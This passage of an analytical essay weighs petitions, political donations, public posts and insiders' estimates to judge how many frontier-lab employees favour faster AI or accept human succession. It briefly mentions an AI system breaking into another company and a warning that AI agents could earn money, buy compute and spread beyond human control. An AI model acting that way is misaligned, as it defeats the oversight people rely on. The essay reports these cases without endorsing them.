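Earlier statements are a poor basis for comparison because few lab employees signed them or they were not about pace. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not mention speed, and its organizers published only the names of people they considered prominent enough, so even an exact count of the lab staff listed would mostly measure seniority. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence did concern pace, since signers called for a prohibition,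 but only six current Anthropic employees signed. In February 2026 staff at Google and OpenAI wrote in support of Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios counted more than 200 signers at first, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the number at nearly a thousand. An accelerationist could consistently sign that letter, because it was about how the military may use AI.

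Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed the military letter, while 521 people at the same two companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by July 28. So more than 400 people who signed the military letter had not signed this one. Some had surely left by then, and many others may work in parts of Google that have little to do with AI. But the gap makes it harder to explain OpenAI's and Google's low totals by saying that their employees are too nervous to sign anything. Either fewer of them agreed with pacing, or fewer of them heard about the statement in time.

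### The missing accelerationist petition

The coverage by Nolan, Willison and Zvi identifies no lab employee who openly refused to sign. Zvi mentions opponents who denounced any preparation for pacing as a step toward international tyranny, but does not say that any of them worked at a lab. One might expect some public objections if accelerationists were common at the labs, but staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had an obvious reason to keep quiet, as they would have been contradicting their own companies. Some who declined to sign may also have shared Soares's opinion that the statement was too weak.

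There also seems to be no rival petition. Willison's summary of that summer's open letters includes none in which lab staff opposed pacing. The closest is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, which Microsoft coordinated and 235 companies signed, including NVIDIA and Amazon. The companies argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that openly released models let more people find and fix weaknesses. They wanted to prevent restrictions on open models, a goal an accelerationist would support. But the signatories were companies, not their employees, and the letter did not address how fast AI should advance. OpenAI later signed it and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so it evidently saw no conflict between them.

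How much the lack of a petition shows depends on how eager accelerationists would be to write one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks accelerationists are equally likely to be common or rare at the labs, and that the chance of a petition appearing by now would be 80% if they were common and 5% if they were rare. Seeing no petition should then lower the probability that they are common from 50% to about 17%. If the 80% were 30% instead, the probability would fall only to about 42%.

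Employees who liked the current pace of AI development probably would not have been very eager to petition for it. AI was already advancing extremely fast, and *Pacing the Frontier* had not asked anyone to slow it, so they had nothing to petition for and could support the pace simply by going to work. A petition would also have needed an organizer, and the statement had two nonprofits behind it. The weeks after an AI system had broken into another company were also a bad time to campaign against slowing AI development. The 42% figure therefore seems closer to the truth than the 17% figure.

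The lack of an employee petition against slowing down would be stronger evidence if the government proposed to limit how fast labs can develop frontier AI, because employees who opposed the limit would then have something to lose by staying silent. The closest test was California's SB 1047. Only five people who listed a frontier lab or its parent company signed the request to veto it, but the bill would have imposed safety duties on developers without limiting their speed.

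## Political donations by employees

Unlike signing *Pacing the Frontier*, political donations cost money, and US law makes many of them public, so they show which causes lab employees will pay for. Before the November 2026 congressional elections, employees could fund groups and candidates who wanted stricter AI laws, or groups that opposed such laws. Nearly all the employees known to have given supported stricter laws, but most of the money went to groups opposing them, because OpenAI's president and his wife gave far more than everyone else.

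### What the filings record

An employee can legally give a candidate's campaign up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and general election. Employees can also give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Campaigns and super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes a donor's name, employer, occupation and the amount given once the donor's gifts add up to $200, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

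These records contain errors. Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, found $17,500 of donations that listed OpenAI as the employer of someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Transformer's list of Google donors, compiled from the filings, shows one researcher giving $14,000 to a single candidate. That is twice the legal limit, so the list probably includes duplicates or money that the campaign had to return.

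Searching by employer also misses donations from employees' spouses. Anna Brockman, the wife of OpenAI's president, gave as much as he did to the same super PAC. A search for "OpenAI" in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* finds his half of the money but not hers, because her employer field contains only a note that the committee had asked for the information.

Some employees can't appear in the records because US law bars foreign nationals from donating unless they have a green card. This probably excludes many staff, since the labs recruit worldwide and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The records therefore can't be used to tell which of these employees would donate if they were allowed to and which don't care about AI policy.

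Donors can also give to nonprofits that spend on elections without naming their funders. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls these "dark money" groups. They include Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation, and Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety. A lab employee could have given a large sum to either without any public record.

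The visible donors are therefore a small and unusual group. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, described them to Mission Local as workers with strong political opinions, money to give and, presumably, job security.

### Who funds Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the closest thing to an accelerationist cause that these donors can support. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched as a $100 million super PAC network to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* describes its backers as executives and investors who want rapid AI development and lighter regulation. The group denies opposing all regulation and says it supports federal rules that don't stifle innovation. Its donors may therefore accept some binding rules, though they presumably want fewer than its opponents do.

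Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and Anna Brockman each gave the super PAC Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025. The couple promised the group $50 million and had paid half of it by June 2026. Gizmodo reported that they also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. A reported total of $50 million can therefore refer to either their pledge to Leading the Future or their combined gifts to the two groups.

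The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. Together with the Brockmans' money, these donations account for $75.1 million of the $75.8 million the super PAC reported receiving through June 30, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. All other donors combined therefore gave at most about $700,000.

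None of that remainder appears to have come from rank-and-file lab employees. In early June, Brockman was the only OpenAI employee whom Transformer listed as a donor to Leading the Future, and it listed no donors to the group from Google. All of the super PAC's money in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). No later report seems to name an ordinary lab employee as a donor, although a few people at Meta or xAI could have given small sums unnoticed.

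### Guardrails Alliance and Public First

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that supports stricter AI safety rules and workers' rights. When it launched in June 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, described it as a $5 million effort by tech workers and unions. It had raised about $742,000 by the end of that month.

In July, WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given Guardrails more than $215,000. According to Fearn, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave $200,000, and the researchers Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each. Those gifts total $215,000, and Guardrails said that at least three more current employees would appear in later filings. WIRED's total excludes former staff such as David Farhi, a research manager who left OpenAI in 2025, whose gift is mentioned separately in the version of the story reposted by Fast Feed.

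Public filings through June 30 showed only the gifts from Cerón Uribe and Wu, which totaled $205,000. The gifts from Steele and Wolfe, and the figure of seven, come from what Guardrails told WIRED. One person gave 93% of the $215,000.

Public First is a super PAC that supports candidates from both parties who favor AI safeguards. It raised $3.41 million in the second quarter of 2026. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) names eight donors, all of whom worked at frontier labs, and they gave all but $250 of that total.

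| Donor | Employer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic (chief executive) | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $999,900 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | Anthropic | $5,000 |
| Dillon Bowen | OpenAI | $5,000 |

Excluding Amodei's $1 million, lab employees gave about $2.41 million. Axios correctly reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employees had collectively given more than $2 million, but OpenAI staff gave only 0.2% of it, a much smaller share than readers might infer from that description.

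Anthropic itself also gave $20 million to Public First Action, the affiliated nonprofit, but a company donation isn't evidence of what employees think.

Donations to candidates involve more people and smaller sums. The two main recipients were Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Both were running for Congress. In a Mission Local analysis, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, Pho and Waldron (2026) counted the donors in filings from January 2025 to June 2026.

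| Lab | Donors to Bores | Total | Donors to Wiener | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 | $254,000 | 34 | About $200,000 |
| OpenAI | 16 | $86,000 | 17 | $93,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Not given | Not given | 4 | About $19,000 |

Even at Anthropic, few employees donated. Transformer found that Anthropic's staff had given more than $880,000 directly to campaigns by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor. That implies about 70 donors, or roughly 2% of the company. These donors agreed with their chief executive, so giving carried little professional risk. An Anthropic employee who wanted to fund Leading the Future might have worried that colleagues would find the gift in the FEC's database, and so made no political donations.

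### OpenAI by dollars and by donors

At OpenAI, the side with more donors received less money. Employees gave about $640,000 to groups and candidates that Leading the Future opposed or that wanted stricter AI rules. This includes the $215,000 for Guardrails, $200,000 from Cerón Uribe to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, and Bowen's $5,000 for Public First. The remaining $220,000 or so went directly to Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, another congressional candidate.

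| Measure | Leading the Future | Other side | Leading the Future's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars, including Anna Brockman's | $25 million | About $640,000 | 98% |
| OpenAI employees who gave | 1 | At least 17 | At most 6% |

There were at least 17 donors, even if everyone who gave to Bores also gave to Wiener. If nobody gave to both, there were at least 33.

The number of donors is a better measure of how common accelerationist views are than the amount donated, which mostly reflects how rich the donors are. Brockman is one employee no matter how much he gives. The other side's total has the same problem on a smaller scale, because about two thirds of it came from Cerón Uribe.

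But the number of donors doesn't directly measure employees' views on AI either. OpenAI has its main offices in San Francisco, which Wiener represented in the state senate, so some employees may have liked his housing policies or known him as their local politician. Gifts to Bores are better evidence of views on AI because he was running for a seat in Manhattan, where most OpenAI employees can't vote. Even so, Bores and Wiener are both Democrats, and some donors may have been thinking mainly about Trump.

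The donors also came disproportionately from safety work. Wolfe and Steele are alignment researchers, Wu is a safety researcher, and Cerón Uribe has spent years on reducing AI's harms to society. Transformer noted that many of OpenAI's largest campaign donors seem to have similar jobs. People in these jobs are likely to favor safety laws, so their donations don't show what a typical product engineer thinks. Joseph is an exception, because he leads the training of Anthropic's base models, which directly makes AI more capable. He gave $250,000 to a group that supports regulating AI.

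Seventeen donors are about 0.2% of OpenAI's staff, using the previous section's rough estimate of 8,500 employees. Supporters of stricter rules would make up 10% of the company if one in 50 of them donated, and half if one in 250 did. Based on the donors alone, the accelerationist share could be as high as about 99.8%.

### Why accelerationists might not donate

The lack of ordinary employees among Leading the Future's donors looks like evidence that accelerationists are rare at the labs. OpenAI employees who donated to it would have been siding with Brockman, the company's president, while those who gave to Guardrails were publicly opposing him. Accelerationists were therefore probably more willing to donate than Guardrails supporters, yet only Brockman gave to Leading the Future.

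The difference is probably due largely to how much money each group already had. A $5,000 gift raised Guardrails' receipts by about 0.7%, but it would have raised Leading the Future's by less than 0.01%. An accelerationist at OpenAI had little reason to give to Leading the Future when three very rich families were already funding it. The network couldn't spend all the money it had, and it still reported $34 million in cash late in the campaign, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

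The two sides also have different customs of giving. Transformer attributes part of the employees' giving to effective altruism, whose followers often pledge to give away much of their income and discuss online which candidates to support. Accelerationists have no comparable tradition. If people worried about AI are ten times as likely as accelerationists to donate for this reason, a ratio of 17 donors to one would mean that the worried group is only 1.7 times as large.

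Gifts to candidates would make a fairer comparison, because the law limits their size, so a billionaire's gift can't make an employee's $3,500 pointless. An employee who disliked Bores's AI law could have given to one of his opponents, such as Micah Lasher, who won the primary. Transformer's list for OpenAI includes only one gift to a candidate other than Bores or Wiener, $500 from an attorney to Haley Stevens. But Transformer tracks only some recipients, so employees may have given to other industry-friendly candidates without appearing on the list. Searching the public FEC data for all lab employees' gifts to candidates whom Leading the Future supported would settle this.

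The available records make it unlikely that OpenAI has many accelerationists who are eager to spend money on politics regardless of how much it will achieve. That is a narrow group, since an engineer who wants AI to advance as fast as possible could reasonably decide that building it is a better use of her time and money than paying for television advertisements.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

Brockman's donations caused trouble at OpenAI long before most of its employees' gifts became public. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Staff were also unhappy that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability, a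 position the company later dropped.

On June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public response for employees, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). In that response, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

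Some employees welcomed the post. Wolfe was happy with it and added that he disliked many things he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, was pleased that staff could now show the post to people who work in Congress.

The post did not mention Lehane's role in creating the group. Transformer also obtained a text message in which the head of Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, named OpenAI as one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money. The nonprofit's head may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, whose gifts to the super PAC could have reached the nonprofit indirectly.

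Ten days after the post, Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming a distraction for them, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the message became public only at the end of September, when The New York Times reported it.

Lovely's headline credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down. Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside the company, but it has an obvious interest in claiming a victory. The timing leaves room for doubt, because Leading the Future had said the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, and it hadn't arrived by the end of March, well before the May meeting. Staff pressure may explain why Brockman eventually decided not to pay, but it explains the original delay less well.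 He had also said in May that he didn't agree with all of Leading the Future's spending decisions.

Brockman's message and the public remarks of Wolfe and Jain don't show how many employees were on each side. Brockman had probably heard from more than two or three employees before he apologized to staff, but a few dozen determined people in a company of thousands could fill a Slack channel. Employees who approved of the donations had little reason to argue for them, since Brockman was already spending the money.

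The critics' reasons also varied. Some disliked Leading the Future's methods, and Build American AI later admitted that one of its contractors had run anonymous accounts on X that posed as ordinary users. Others thought company leaders were trying to block regulation. Cerón Uribe told WIRED he was worried that his years of safety research would "have gone to waste" without rules to hold companies accountable. His reason is direct evidence that he doesn't oppose restraint, unlike a complaint about fake accounts, which a committed accelerationist might also make.

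### Is Brockman an accelerationist?

Brockman seems to be the only lab employee whose donations clearly identify him as an accelerationist, but his later actions make that identification much less certain. The Taiwanese report *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* (鉅亨網) describes him joining other technology executives in signing an AI safety agreement promoted by Trump, and promising to accept independent audits.

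The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that he and Sam Altman went further on November 30, 2026, proposing that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

This proposal would require a lab that reached a limit without adequate safeguards to stop there, so a person who rejects any coordinated ability to slow AI could not sincerely make it. It is also hard to reconcile with successionism. But it is an agreement between labs, so Brockman could support it and still oppose most of the laws that Bores and Wiener have written. He could also want AI to advance as fast as the limits allow.

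He may have changed his mind in the year after his donations, when there were several serious security incidents and a good deal of anger from his own staff. It is fair to give the $25 million in donations more weight than his endorsement of limits, which commits him to little until someone enforces them. But the donations funded a group whose position was also changing. In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal law to override state AI laws. By mid-2026, Leading the Future had endorsed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions of dollars to keep one of the act's authors out of Congress.

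## What employees say in public

Few lab employees donate to political groups, but many post about AI, and some write essays or appear on podcasts. These public statements are more direct evidence than donations of what employees think about the pace of AI. A post can show that someone at a lab holds a view, and sometimes why. But posts are a poor guide to how many colleagues agree, because speaking publicly is riskier for some employees than for others.

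### From extinction risk to succession

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is among the more worried employees. In September 2026, he posted in support of a colleague who had just resigned in protest, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios, he put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

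Hubinger wrote "we" but gave the number only for himself. He was also estimating risk, not saying how fast AI development should go, but he was agreeing with a post that accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing, so it is very unlikely that he meant to encourage more speed.

That same week OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a personal essay that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. Few accelerationists would describe their own position as racing at all costs, so someone with accelerationist views could still agree with him. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, responded to such warnings by pointing out that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. This is a good reason to discount a company's official statements,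 but a weaker reason to doubt what one of its scientists writes in a personal essay.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is harder to place, and someone who had read only one of his two posts could easily misclassify him. In an essay that September, he warned that AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control, and that a "genuine loss of control event is entirely possible" unless people act. In the other post, he expected a well-paced slowdown to leave AI advancing faster than it does today.

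Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was probably the best-known critic of AI regulation at any frontier lab. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", though he was more willing to accept rules for products that use AI. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) reconstructs the argument he made on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining designs over decades, without first discovering a general theory of safety. He expects AI to improve gradually too, so he thinks developers can add guardrails at each stage and people can use better-behaved systems against any that go rogue.

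This only works if people survive the early failures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, objected on the same podcast that an existential disaster allows no second chance. LeCun could reply that gradual progress makes the first failures small. So they disagree mainly about how suddenly dangerous abilities will arrive, and LeCun's opposition to restraint depends heavily on his forecast of gradual progress, which could be wrong.

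Open successionists are rare among people who have worked at the labs. One is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who worked at DeepMind's Edmonton office before it closed in 2023. That September he posted that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". This is partly a prediction, but advising people not to fear succession is a judgment about whether it would be acceptable. Sutton was no longer a lab employee when he posted this.

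In early 2024, roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that "pretty much nothing needs to change course to achieve AGI" and called worrying about timelines "idle anxiety, outside your control". Neither remark shows that he wanted AI to advance faster. The first is a forecast that someone who dreaded AGI could also have made, and the second is advice about how to live. His relaxed tone does suggest that he didn't mind the pace. He later signed the pacing statement.

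Guillaume Verdon co-founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. When he announced the movement in May 2022, he seems to have been working on quantum technology at X, the experimental division of Google's parent company, rather than at DeepMind or Google Brain. His views are therefore weaker evidence about the labs than those of someone who worked at one. Forbes published his real name in December 2023. The pseudonym suggests that he saw some downside to promoting e/acc under his own name, though people also use pseudonyms for fun.

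### What podcast guests argue

Truong and colleagues avoided cherry-picking quotations by analyzing every available episode of Fridman's podcast. The first version of their study covers 463 transcripts up to April 2025, and the revised version extends to March 2026.

Three language models coded the interviews. Two separately broke down what each guest said about AI into conclusions and supporting premises, and the third compared the results and settled the differences. Models also sorted each conclusion into one to three topics and labeled it optimistic, pessimistic or neutral on each. A conclusion could get opposite labels on different topics. For example, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine argued that current dangers come from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from AI being too capable. This counted as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

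The revised version contains 1,943 conclusions with 3,215 labels, of which 37% are optimistic, 43% pessimistic and 20% neutral. Truong and colleagues then estimated how the labels vary with a guest's profession. Their coefficients imply the following percentages for a male guest at the average point in the series.

| Guest's profession | Optimistic | Neutral | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 29% | 20% | 51% |
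| Industry leader | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Industry technical staff | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Creative or media | 25% | 10% | 65% |

Industry leaders were more optimistic than academics, and there was weaker evidence that they were less pessimistic. Technical staff were clearly less pessimistic than academics. Their share of optimistic conclusions also looks higher, but in the model, which compares optimistic conclusions with neutral ones, they did not differ from academics.

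These results are not very stable. In the first version, which had 1,130 conclusions, industry executives were no more optimistic than academics and only weakly less pessimistic, and technical staff did not differ significantly from academics on either measure. The revision added newer interviews and changed the coding, so it may be better, but findings that appear in only one of two versions deserve some caution.

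The guests are also far from a representative sample of lab employees. Fridman invites people whom a large audience will listen to for two or three hours, such as Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. An account manager or a junior engineer at OpenAI has almost no chance of appearing. "Industry" includes companies that build robots or chips as well as the frontier labs, and about 88% of the guests who discussed AI risk in the first version were men. Leaders also have much more reason than junior employees do to defend their industry in front of millions of people. Truong and colleagues assume only that guests are trying to be coherent, not that they are sincere.

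Even among these guests, optimism is different from accelerationism, and an accelerationist can be pessimistic about jobs. The study comes closest to covering successionism in its catalog of arguments about extinction. Four guests were on the optimistic side because they thought machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died out. This shows that some people hold the view, but not how many people at the labs do.

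The study is more useful for explaining why people disagree. For each pair of opposing arguments about existential risk, the study used models to identify root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on an earlier disagreement. On average, 40% of these were about causes, 26% about forecasts, and only 11% about values. If lab employees resemble the guests in this respect, many who favor speed do so because they expect AI to be controllable. A serious accident could change their minds, and their old posts would then no longer represent their views. Guests did become more pessimistic after ChatGPT's release, with the odds of a pessimistic conclusion rising by almost half.

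### When a minority writes most of the posts

The podcast data, like social media, also overrepresent people who say more. Each label counts once, so a guest who draws 20 conclusions has ten times the weight of a guest who draws two. The differences are far larger on X because some employees post every day and most hardly ever do.

Suppose that 10% of a lab's staff are accelerationists and that each of them posts about AI five times as often as everyone else. For every 100 employees, the ten accelerationists write 50 posts in the time that the other 90 write 90. Accelerationists therefore write 50 of the 140 posts, or about 36%. If *a* is their share of the staff and *k* is how many times as often they post, their share of posts is

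*ka*/(*ka* + 1 − *a*).

A reader sees the posts and wants to know *a*. The same 36% is consistent with very different workforces.

| How often accelerationists post, relative to others (*k*) | Accelerationist share of staff if they write 36% of posts |
|---|---|
| 10 times as often | 5% |
| 5 times as often | 10% |
| Twice as often | 22% |
| Equally often | 36% |
| Half as often | 53% |
| One fifth as often | 74% |

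Counting authors instead of posts would keep one frequent poster from counting as dozens of people, but it would still miss employees who never post.

Differences in how many views posts get distort the picture further. If each accelerationist post in the first example also got three times as many views as other posts, accelerationists would account for 63% of what readers saw, although they make up only 10% of the staff. A funny or outrageous post in favor of speed probably gets more views than a measured one about liability law. But journalists have the opposite incentive, because a researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone is more newsworthy than a colleague who thinks things are going fine. Someone who follows the labs through X could easily overestimate how many employees are accelerationists, while someone who follows them through newspapers could underestimate it.

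### The price of speaking

Whether *k* is above or below one depends partly on what employees stand to lose. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said this equity had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from the agreement not to criticize it.

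OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements probably suppressed cautious views more than accelerationist ones, although in principle they also barred former employees from criticizing the company as too timid. Someone who thinks OpenAI is reckless can hardly explain why without disparaging it, whereas someone who thinks AI should go faster can usually blame regulators. Public statements by people who left OpenAI before May 2024 may therefore make its staff seem more eager for speed than they were. The agreements bound people only after they left, but current employees who knew about them also had a reason to be careful about what they said.

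The following month, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to give up such agreements, create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked for protection for employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

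Eleven of the letter's 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current employees all signed anonymously. Only about a fifth of the pacing statement's signers from companies other than Google withheld their names. If current OpenAI staff had been equally willing to be named in 2024, the chance that all four would sign anonymously would have been about one in 600. Four is a small number, and the letter's signers were unusually worried about retaliation, but the difference fits the idea that employees speak more freely when their leaders agree with them.

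The only current employee to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employers. The signers asked for the right to criticize, not for slower AI development, so an accelerationist could have signed too.

Equity still matters to what employees say in public, even though OpenAI has dropped its threat. Employees who lose their jobs usually forfeit their unvested shares, which at a fast-growing lab can be worth more than several years' salary. Shares also give employees a reason to sound enthusiastic, since a post about how quickly the models are improving may raise the company's value.

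Communications rules can also discourage employees from expressing enthusiasm. US securities law restricts what a company may say while it registers a public sale of shares, as Anthropic did in October 2026, and lawyers normally tell staff not to promote the business during that time. Boasting about the next model creates more legal risk than voicing fears of extinction, because the company has to disclose its risks to investors anyway. Posts from Anthropic employees in late 2026 may therefore lean toward caution because of these rules, regardless of what the employees believe.

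Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a danger or a crime, so they offer limited help to employees who post that AI should advance more slowly or faster.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

The clearest recent test of what an employee can safely do was OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). A week later, OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave few details but said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers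 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers replied in an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of much of the letter, along with the researchers' separate statements.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that examined the Hugging Face breach. He was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents think. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to preserve that ability. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

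Wang, by contrast, said the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's mailbox. By her account, she had been given access for recruitment work, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message because her inbox mixed the executive's mail with her own, and she reported it within minutes.

OpenAI and the researchers contradict each other most directly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies are clear. The researchers wrote that nobody had handled an investigation like the Hugging Face one before, and that the company was still working out its policies. Both could be partly right if a general rule about confidential information was clear but how it applied to METR was not. The researchers have given a much fuller account, but they have an obvious interest in how it sounds, and OpenAI may have legal reasons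 for giving less detail.

Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that the researchers feared a "chilling" effect. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had until the week before, because nobody knew anymore what could get them fired. For judging employees' public statements, this effect matters more than who was right about the dismissals.

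OpenAI did not accuse the three of posting an opinion, so an engineer who only writes that AI is moving too fast is in a different position. But safety researchers often know the most about the dangers, and they handle sensitive information every day and need to talk to outsiders. Uncertainty about the rules is therefore likely to silence them more than a product engineer who would like AI to go faster. From October 2026 onward, a lack of cautious posts from OpenAI staff is weaker evidence that they are content with the pace.

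We don't know how large the effect was. The researchers were describing people they had just stopped working with, who had good reason to be upset at the time. Comparing the same OpenAI employees' posts from September and November would give a better idea, though many things besides the dismissals happened that autumn.

### Costly opinions differ between labs

Cautious opinions are not always the risky ones to express. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed the pacing statement, and Pachocki and Ball published their warnings as senior staff. At OpenAI, supporting an eventual slowdown seems to have been fairly safe in the summer of 2026, when the company had endorsed the idea, though giving outsiders information about its models was evidently not safe.

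Anthropic's chief executive signed the pacing statement, and its head of alignment science says publicly that AI could kill everyone. An engineer there who thinks such fears are silly and wants models released faster would be contradicting both of them, and might reasonably keep quiet to avoid a reputation for carelessness. At xAI, where nobody had signed the statement by July 28, an engineer who wanted to slow down would probably feel similar pressure to keep quiet. Employees can feel this pressure without any threat from management, since most people dislike arguing with their colleagues.

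Public statements are likely to make labs look more different than they are, because employees may post more when they agree with their leaders. Suppose two labs each have 20% accelerationists. At the first, where leaders preach caution, accelerationists post a third as often as everyone else. At the second, where leaders celebrate speed, they post three times as often. Accelerationists then write 8% of the posts from the first lab and 43% of those from the second, even though opinion is the same at both. Real labs may still differ in opinion, because people choose employers they agree with.

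## What insiders and reporters say their colleagues believe

Lab employees who would never post about AI may still tell colleagues what they think, or speak anonymously to reporters. Accounts of these conversations can include opinions that are missing from public statements. But few people have tried to estimate how many of their colleagues hold a view, and the only percentages concern successionism. Everyone else uses words such as "some", "small" and "common".

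### Who would accept human extinction

AI safety researcher Andrew Critch estimated in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, felt "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He had talked to hundreds of colleagues in the field, and wrote that many of them had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

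Critch gives no separate figure for lab staff, and the field is much wider than the frontier labs. On the forum LessWrong, he says he heads a start-up and works part-time as a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, so his colleagues presumably include many academics and founders.

His idea of a successionist also differs from the one used here. It is narrower, since it covers only people who accept that AI will drive humanity extinct within our lifetimes, not those who would merely let AI make the decisions. But it is also broader, because the motives he lists include selfishness and shortsightedness as well as the belief that AI systems are humanity's children. An engineer who accepts human extinction because he wants to get rich first would count, even if he sees nothing good in it.

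A second set of figures from Critch is higher. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, reports his estimate that about 5% of AI professionals think humans should accept extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because they expect AI to be morally superior. The total is between 10% and 15%, depending on how much the two groups overlap, so even the low end matches the top of his 2024 range. The most likely explanation is that both sets of figures are loose impressions, though he may have met different people since 2024, or more people may have come to hold the view. The commentary does not describe the conversations behind the figures. It also calls for the government to limit the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies, and a high estimate helps its case.

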